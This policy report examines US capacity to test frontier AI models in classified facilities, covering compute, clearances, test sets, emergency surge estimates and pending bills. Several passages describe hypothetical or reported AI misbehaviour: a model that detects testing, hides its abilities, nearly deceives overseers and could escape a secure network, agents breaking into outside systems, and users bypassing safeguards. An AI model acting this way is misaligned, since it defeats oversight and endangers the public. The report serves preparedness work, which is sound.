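Amazon has announced the largest expansion. In November 2025 it said it would spend up to $50 billion on AI computing for the US government and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, with construction to begin in 2026. That could power about 650,000 accelerators, at about two kilowatts each including cooling. However, the plan covers Amazon's unclassified government cloud as well as its Secret and Top Secret regions, and the company has not published how the capacity will be divided among them.

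The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for data centres that could resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". This level of protection resembles RAND's Security Level 5 (SL5), which nobody could achieve in 2024. The plan's first step was to create technical standards, which the Pentagon was drafting in 2026, according to the America First Policy Institute.

The institute wants Congress to go further and order new or converted data centres with the equivalent of at least 100,000 H100 chips, accredited for compartmented intelligence. It suggests a schedule as short as 18 months, which some commercial builders have managed. A classified site would also need accreditation and workers with security clearances, so 18 months looks optimistic.

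| Computers | Status | Publicly known scale |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Livermore | In use | 44,544 accelerators |
| Venado, Los Alamos | In use | 2,560 accelerators |
| Central Command's chips | Acquired in 2025 | 28 accelerators |
| Amazon's classified regions | In use, short of new chips in May 2026 | Secret |
| Mission, a classified supercomputer for Los Alamos | Expected in 2027 | No final chip count published |
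| Spy agencies' faster purchase | Under way in May 2026 | $800 million |
| Spy agencies' main purchase | Awaiting Congress in May 2026 | $9 billion |
| Amazon's government expansion | Announced in 2025 | Nearly 1.3 gigawatts, partly unclassified |
| AI Action Plan data centres | Standards in draft | None |
| America First Policy Institute's data centres | Proposal | At least 100,000 H100s or the equivalent |

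### People

A new Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average in late 2024, according to Defense Department figures that leave out the slowest tenth of cases. Such averages are only a rough guide. GAO found ODNI's data too unreliable to show what share of agencies met their clearance deadlines, and a separate 2023 review found that several of seven intelligence organisations did not record their times accurately.

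GAO also found that agencies have missed their goals for nearly every phase of the process. In 2016, the Defense Department began developing a new computer system for background investigations that was supposed to make vetting faster. It expected to finish in 2019, but the target is now fiscal year 2027 (GAO, 2026).

These delays affect CISA, one of the agencies that help write the classified hacking benchmark. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, reported in September that CISA was rebuilding its workforce after cuts the year before. The agency was prioritizing operational teams and regional staff, so few of the 250 prospective hires may be AI testers.

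Cleared staff also need the right skills, and people who understand frontier models can earn far more outside government. The America First Policy Institute puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000, while pay for most federal technical jobs is capped at $195,200. It also says that most staff at AI developers are foreign nationals, and clearances normally go only to US citizens.

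The government's Tech Force programme, announced in December 2025, is meant to bring in about 1,000 technical specialists for one or two years each. It attracted more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. But someone on a one-year term who waited eight months for a clearance would have four months left for classified work. The programme would help testing most if it recruited people who already had clearances.

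CAISI has 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that CAISI has lost staff and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. IFP puts the 2026 figure at $15 million because it includes part of a loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing.

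The NSA doesn't publish the size of its AI centre. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency planned to create five mission centres, starting in October. A new AI centre could bring more testers together, but it could also consist largely of people who already did the work.

If the NSA and each of the ten national laboratories in the TRAINS Taskforce had a team the size of CAISI's, the twelve teams, including CAISI's own, would have 240 to 360 specialist testers, which is a rough bound on the total. The assumption is probably too generous for some laboratories and could be far too low for the NSA. Not all of the testers would have clearances, and few of those who did could judge an answer about nuclear weapons.

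### Test sets

Once specialists have written a classified test set, staff can copy it to any site accredited to hold it. The supply of tests therefore depends more on which dangers they cover and how long they stay useful than on the number of copies.

The public record shows classified tests for hacking and for nuclear and radiological risks. For chemical and biological weapons, it shows only that Biden's memorandum, since rescinded, requested a pilot project, though agencies may have carried it out anyway.

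IFP estimates that CAISI would need $24.6 million a year to develop evaluations and standards properly. It expects most of the effort to come early, because finished tests could be used for many years before needing major updates. Tests are more likely to last that long for nuclear weapons, where the physics doesn't change, than for hacking. Software makers fix the flaws that a hacking test relies on, and a test that every new model passes can no longer identify the most dangerous ones.

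Testing also requires people, even with a good test set. IFP points out that testers have to experiment with a model's scaffolding to find its best performance, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning. They may find that the model failed because a question was faulty, or succeeded only by trying every possible answer.

### The cost of the NSA's tests

The Washington Sun reported on 24 September 2026 that the NSA was spending billions of dollars that year on testing models, with computing as the largest cost. It also reported that a broader federal system could cost tens of billions a year. The NSA's budget is classified, and no public budget document confirms either figure.

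The New York Times story shows that the government was seeking billions of dollars for computing, but it doesn't confirm the Sun's account. The money was for several spy agencies, and for using AI as well as testing it. The $800 million that officials could move quickly is also well short of "billions".

At an assumed price of $4 per chip per hour, $1 billion would pay for about 28,500 chips running all year. Classified clouds that were short of chips in May could hardly have supplied several times that number for testing alone. The NSA may instead have been buying machines that would last for years and that analysts would also use. According to leaked documents, the agency's whole budget was $10.8 billion in 2013, so a testing programme costing several billion would take a large share even after years of growth.

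The Sun's figure is therefore believable as spending on computers that the NSA uses partly for tests, but much less so as the cost of the tests themselves.

Estimates for civilian testing are far lower. IFP calculates that CAISI could carry out all its AI Action Plan tasks for $84 million a year, including about $6 million for computing. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI evaluation as Britain does, the total would be $850 million. Tens of billions would be more than ten times that. The higher figure probably covers a different kind of system, in which the government owns large classified data centres and runs thousands of agents on long tasks.

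### The NSA and the national laboratories

VandeHei cites no source for his statement that only the NSA has the technical skill and staff to red-team top models. He notes that tens of thousands of people work at its Fort Meade compound, but most of them do other work. CAISI is too small to do the testing alone, so the national laboratories are the main reason to doubt his claim.

NIST named ten laboratories as founding members of the TRAINS Taskforce: the three weapons laboratories, Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River. Not all ten are classified test sites. Lawrence Berkeley, for example, does no classified research, though its scientists can still help design unclassified tests.

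The weapons laboratories are a better counterexample. They have scientists who can recognise a dangerous answer about nuclear weapons, and large classified machines with accelerators, including El Capitan and Venado. NNSA also spent about a year red teaming Claude, starting before the NSA had any public role in testing companies' models. In May 2026 the laboratories may have been better equipped than the NSA to run some new models, although they would have had to interrupt other work to do so.

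VandeHei also mentions the ability to deal with a sudden crisis in encryption, and the NSA may well be the only agency that can do both jobs. It is probably also the best at testing hacking ability, since its staff break into foreign networks as part of their work. But the NSA can't simply lend those staff to NNSA when weapons testers are short-handed, because most would lack both the nuclear knowledge and permission to see Restricted Data.

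## Testing many models at once in an emergency

A routine pre-release test covers one model, on a date its developer chose. In an emergency, officials might want test results for several companies' models within days, including models the companies use only internally. They might also have to retest each model after a repair and keep a dangerous model secured while investigators study it.

No US plan for testing many models at once in classified facilities during an emergency appears to be public. After a simulated crisis described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, one participant said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. That is one person's impression, but the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, also found gaps. It wanted the government to build up its ability to respond to AI incidents, and considered the White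 House's AI Action Plan too general about how to do so and under what authority.

### What could set off an emergency

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, work through three scenarios, which would make quite different demands on test sites.

In the most detailed scenario, AI suddenly speeds up AI research. A company's existing model already makes its research two or three times faster, and early estimates suggest the new model would make it ten times faster. The company fears that a less careful competitor will reach that speed first, so it lets the model run much of the research. Each improvement makes the next one come sooner, until the company loses control of the process.

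The company's own tests show that the model can find flaws in the software that contains it and is close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it. It can also recognise when someone is testing it, so good behaviour during a test would be weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

Officials who learned of this would want to test the new model immediately, and then other developers' internal models, because a competitor might be only weeks behind. But a classified site is a poor place to measure how much a model speeds up AI research, because that takes research code, training data and many chips, all of which the company already has. The company's records of its experiments might be better evidence than any test. Wasil and colleagues recommend stationing government auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors used in nuclear safety. These auditors would be well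 placed to read those records. A classified site could examine narrower dangers, such as whether the model could break out of a secure network, which the NSA's hacking benchmark would help test.

In another scenario, a foreign government steals a model's weights. Officials might have only one model to examine, but they would need to know what that government could do with it after removing its refusals. If they had tested a version with reduced safeguards before release, they would already have most of the answer.

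The remaining scenario probably involves the most models. In it, users bypass a released model's safeguards and use the model to develop a biological weapon. The same method might work on other companies' models, so officials would have to test those too, and then test every fix. If five developers each had two current models, officials would have ten to test.

Testing would sometimes have to wait until responders had contained the AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) covers cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework for managing such incidents that begins with containing the system and neutralising the threat. Responders would spend the first hours closing accounts and cutting network connections, then test other models to find out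 whether they might do the same thing.

The president's advisers would be waiting for the results. RAND runs exercises called Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work as well as people can). Players act out a meeting of the National Security Council's senior members, who have to recommend a response. Such a group would probably find preliminary results within days more useful than thorough ones a month later.

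### Keeping a withdrawn model

A company can withdraw a model without giving it to the government. Anthropic shut down two models in June 2026, for 19 days by De Mooy's count, and nothing public suggests that the government took custody of the weights. Officials might want their own copy if they no longer trusted the company's control of its systems, for example because the model had broken into the company's network.

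An encrypted copy of a model is easy to store but harder to study. To reproduce what the model did, investigators need the exact weights, the serving software, the tools it was using and the logs from the incident. They also need an isolated machine and a record of everyone who has handled the files. Running one copy of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples would occupy 16 chips, possibly for months.

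Destroying the model would protect it from theft, but investigators could no longer check whether the next model had the same fault. Keeping one copy in government custody also does not secure the other copies, which the developer, its cloud suppliers or a thief might have.

### How many sites an emergency would need

A rough estimate needs only three numbers:

sites = models × days per test ÷ days available

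Suppose a site tests one model at a time and spends 30 days on each, the full period allowed by Executive Order 14409. If five developers each produce a new model every 60 days, testing them all requires 5 × 30 ÷ 60, or 2.5 sites.

Suppose officials have to test ten models in one week. At 30 days per test, they need 10 × 30 ÷ 7, or about 43 sites. If they cut each test to three days, they need only five sites, each testing two models in six days.

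The figure of 43 sites is too optimistic because it assumes that testers can finish a 30-day test in a week by dividing it among four or five sites. They could divide the questions and the grading, but not a single task that takes an agent two weeks, so a one-week deadline would require shorter tests however many sites the government has. Each site would also need its own copy of the weights, so guards would have 43 copies to protect.

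The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Assumptions | Sites needed |
|---|---|
| Ten models, one week, 30-day tests | 43 |
| Five models instead of ten | 22 |
| Two weeks instead of one | 22 |
| Ten-day tests | 15 |
| Three-day tests | 5 |
| Three-day tests, with every model repaired and fully retested | 10 |

Halving the number of models has the same effect as doubling the time before the deadline or halving the length of a test. The length of a test still matters most, because it could plausibly vary by a factor of ten and testers can shorten it by preparing in advance. They can't choose how many models are dangerous, and they may have little control over the deadline.

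Repairs use a lot of site time. In the last row, each model has a site to itself for the week, with three days for the first test, one for the repair and three for the second test. A day might be enough to adjust a filter but would rarely be enough to retrain a model.

Five developers may also be too few, since DiMolfetta reported that the NSA wanted access to all AI models. Ten developers would double every figure that depends on the number of developers.

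### Why average capacity is misleading

Three sites look sufficient for a routine load of 2.5, since they leave a sixth of the capacity spare. They would be enough if models arrived at regular intervals. If models arrive at random and each test takes exactly 30 days, the standard formulas for queues give these average waits:

| Sites | Average wait before a test begins |
|---|---|
| 3 | About three weeks |
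| 4 | Three or four days |
| 5 | About one day |

Going from three sites to four increases capacity by only a third but removes most of the waiting. The real queue could be longer than estimated here, because developers often rush to release models in response to each other's launches. If five models arrived in the same week, three sites would start testing three of them, and the other two models would wait a month.

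Waiting could also make tests worse. De Mooy points out that officials have not defined when the 30-day review period starts or what justifies an extension. If the period starts on delivery, testers would have nine days to test a model that had waited three weeks.

The public record shows that at least three classified sites have run a leading model. If all three were free when ten models arrived, they would need four rounds of testing. That would take 120 days with 30-day tests or 12 days with three-day tests, too long in either case for officials who wanted an answer within a week.

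### What a three-day test would miss

A three-day test is realistic only if security officers have already approved the machine and the model runs on it without trouble. Staff might spend the first day installing and checking the copy of the model, the second running tests and the third grading the results.

Experts would have to grade far fewer replies. In the earlier example, two experts spent 20 minutes each on every one of 500 replies. Doing that in one ten-hour day would take 34 experts. Four experts could grade only 60 replies in that time. If ten of the 500 were dangerous, a random sample of 60 would have more than a one-in-four chance of containing none of them. Software could rank the most suspicious replies first, but it might miss those whose danger only a specialist would see.

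In three days, testers would have little time to repeat difficult tasks or find the settings at which an agent performs best. They could not watch how an agent behaves over a week-long job. A model that was hiding its abilities, as the one in Wasil and colleagues' scenario might be, would have to fool them only for those three days.

Even with more time, testing ten models separately would also miss what they can do together. De Mooy argues that important capabilities increasingly come from systems of models that share tools, memory and data. A model that looks harmless on its own might find software flaws that another model could exploit. Testing every pair among ten models would add 45 tests, so testers could try only the combinations people were using.

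A short test is much better at finding danger than at ruling it out, as is a test without internet access. Officials could therefore use short tests to decide which models to examine more closely.

Testers could run automated, unclassified tests of all ten models on the developers' own servers, then test the three most worrying ones for a full week each at classified sites. This would need only three sites but would take longer than a week overall, and the first round could miss a model whose danger shows only in response to classified questions.

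### Ways to add capacity

The methods below solve different problems, and some are useless without others.

| Method | Speed | Cost | Security | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved space in classified clouds | Days, if the chips and software are ready | High every year | Isolated, but company staff run the machines | Intelligence analysts may need the same chips |
| Priority rules at national laboratories | Days | Little cash, but delays to other work | Strong | A model may not run on the laboratory's chips |
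| Standby clearances | Immediate for people already cleared | Low | More people know secrets | People without machines can't test anything |
| Sealed government-run areas at developers' sites | Days once built, but at least six months to build | A few million dollars per room, plus chips | Weights stay on the premises | Relies on the company under suspicion |
| Prepared test sets | Hours to copy | Moderate | Secret questions at more sites | Hacking tests go out of date |
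| New permanent sites | Probably years to build | Highest | Can be designed for guarding weights | Idle between emergencies |

Reserving 624 chips in the cloud, enough to run 1,000 agents together in the earlier example, would cost about $22 million a year at $4 per chip per hour. Doing this for five sites would cost about $109 million. Agencies could save money by letting analysts use the chips on condition that they give them up within a day of being asked, but the same emergency would probably keep the analysts busy too.

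**Priority at the laboratories.** Five groups of 624 chips total 3,120, about 7% of the accelerators in El Capitan, so the government already owns enough chips for the five-site estimate. It may lack serving software that works on El Capitan's AMD chips, permission to interrupt weapons simulations, and testers. Officials could settle the first two before an emergency. Using El Capitan would also put ten models, from either five or ten companies, in one building, which would make them easier to steal together.

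**Standby clearances.** A government could clear retired weapons scientists, university researchers and independent security experts in advance, and call on them in an emergency. A new Top Secret clearance takes about eight months, so applying once the emergency had begun would be too late. The reserve would also need practice, and Wasil and colleagues recommend regular drills. Officials could draw on staff at the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes as outside assessors.

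The government could test models in sealed areas at developers' sites, where it would control a locked room and the machine in it. The company would only have to move its weights within the site, so testers could ask secret questions without waiting for a delivery. An amendment recorded by the House Armed Services Committee in 2025 would have the Pentagon plan how to accredit and build commercial SCIFs open to industry more quickly, which might help with such rooms. The arrangement suits a biological emergency better than a sudden acceleration of research. If a model had already deceived the company's staff or broken into its network, testers would not want to rely on equipment from the company. Each room would also serve only one developer.

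**Prepared test sets** need a short version as well as a full one. Testers should identify the 60 most informative questions before a crisis, by running both versions in routine tests and checking how often the short one leads to the same verdict. Preparing a short version is probably the best use of a small budget, because it reduces the length of a test, which is the assumption that matters most.

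**New permanent sites.** A purpose-built site could have the right chips, separate rooms for different companies' models and strict limits on outgoing data. This is the only one of the six methods that adds many machines and rooms without taking them from someone else, but a new site can't be built in time for an emergency in the next year.

The fastest way to make five simultaneous three-day tests possible is probably to prepare short tests, get machines approved in advance and write priority rules. These steps would not produce 43 sites, and building that many for a single week would be hard to justify.

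### Bills for permanent testing

Members of Congress have proposed several testing programmes, but most of the proposals are more specific about duties than about buildings.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the strictest bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme offering "standardized and classified testing" of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, supply their code, training data and weights. A company that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

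The bill would be useful in an emergency because officials could require a developer to hand over a model. The bill defines developers to include companies that have begun a training run, so this duty probably applies to models not yet released. The Energy Department would also have to recommend containment methods and contingency plans based on the test results.

However, the bill specifies no laboratory, computer or amount of funding. Ninety days is enough to create an office and perhaps borrow a computer, but not to build a site. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing tests and no passing score. Under a literal reading, a developer that cooperated could release its model before testing finished, or after testers had found something alarming. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025)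 lists no action since the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* proposes voluntary testing. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page discussion draft in June to collect comments before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Under the draft on Obernolte's website, the Energy Department and NIST would run a programme of testbeds. They could use the national laboratories' computers and staff, and would set up or use classified testbeds there "if necessary" to look for dangers such as autonomous hacking and help with weapons.

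The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026, another bill before Congress, defines a testbed as a facility or mechanism, "virtual or otherwise". The Great American draft could therefore lead to new secure rooms, or only to new software on existing machines.

The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. That money is also meant to pay for overseeing developers' safety reports and licensing private auditors. Even if CAISI spent a full year's money on reserved cloud space, it would fall slightly short of the $109 million for five sites. Congress would also still have to provide the money, because an authorisation only permits it to do so later.

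The sections on testbeds provide no separate funding. The laboratories would normally charge for their help, though the Secretary of Commerce could waive the payment, and Commerce could not spend the Energy Department's money. In an emergency, a dispute over who pays could easily take a day. A section-by-section summary from Obernolte's office describes a more helpful provision that would let CAISI pay technical experts above the usual federal scale.

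The draft also contains the nearest thing to preparation for a surge, although it doesn't describe it that way. Officials would have to work out how much computing power tests need, look for ways to reduce it and, where practical, develop tests that need high, medium and low amounts. A good test that needs little computing power could be the short version required in an emergency. But without further votes, CAISI's section would expire after three years and the testbed programme after seven.

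Part of the draft became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee since 23 July. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

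The AI Security and Innovation Act has got further. The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June, a week after its introduction, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* says the bill would create a centre at NIST with no power to regulate, make rules or enforce them. An earlier text from the House Science Committee (2026) provides for voluntary agreements with companies to carry out classified and unclassified evaluations. The centre would give CAISI's kind of work a firmer legal basis, but a company could still refuse to hand over a model in an emergency.

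Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

The *Department of Energy AI Act* of 2024, an earlier bill that also lapsed, would have provided much more money, at $2.4 billion a year for five years. It would have funded a broad programme of AI research and computing, and evaluating AI risks was only one part of that.

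The executive branch is working on how to find out about an emergency. The president's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, held its first formal meeting in October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. One of its leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, jailbreaks and similar problems. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

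How early testers are warned could matter as much as the number of sites. The Great American draft would give developers 15 days to report most serious incidents to CAISI, including losing control of a model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. A company that took the full 15 days would delay the testers by more than twice the length of the one-week emergency in the estimate above.

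### The case against standing capacity

Reserving enough sites for an emergency would leave some capacity unused in ordinary months. With a routine load of 2.5 sites, five reserved sites would be half idle, at a cost of about $55 million a year. A site equipped in 2027 might also be unable to run the best models of 2030 because of its aging chips. Skilled testers who spend most of the year waiting will look for other jobs.

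Between emergencies, the sites could, for example, recheck routine results, practise and improve the short tests. That would make the expense easier to justify, but routine work tends to fill whatever capacity exists. Unless someone has the authority to interrupt it, the sites would have no spare capacity when an emergency came.

Security is a stronger objection. An emergency would create more copies to guard and bring several companies' best models to a few sites at once. A spy agency that would otherwise have to steal from five developers could try to steal from one site. Staff would be tired and hurried, and working with temporary colleagues they had never met. Keeping each company's models at a different site would limit the damage from one break-in, and staff could destroy each copy as soon as its test ended, unless it had to be kept as evidence.

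The most serious objection is that officials with standing authority to collect every leading model could abuse that power. They could use the copies for spying, favour one company over another or prolong an emergency to keep a competitor's product off the market. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department develop options that include "potential nationalization" if artificial superintelligence seemed likely. An agency that stood to run the nationalised systems might be too ready to conclude that they were dangerous.

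A voluntary system avoids much of this, but it could fail in the emergency where it is most needed. In the acceleration scenario, the developer keeps going because it fears a competitor, so it has a strong reason to refuse a test that might stop its work, and its competitors would have the same reason.

Congress could reduce the conflict by granting a power to demand models only during a declared emergency. Wasil and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which events should activate emergency plans. A law could list such events, require officials to notify Congress within a day and end the power after 30 days unless Congress extended it. It could also forbid any use of the models except testing. Officials might still interpret the definition of an emergency too broadly, and a list written in 2026 might not cover the emergency that occurs. But a company would know beforehand when it had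 to cooperate, and testers would not have to spend the first week negotiating for access.
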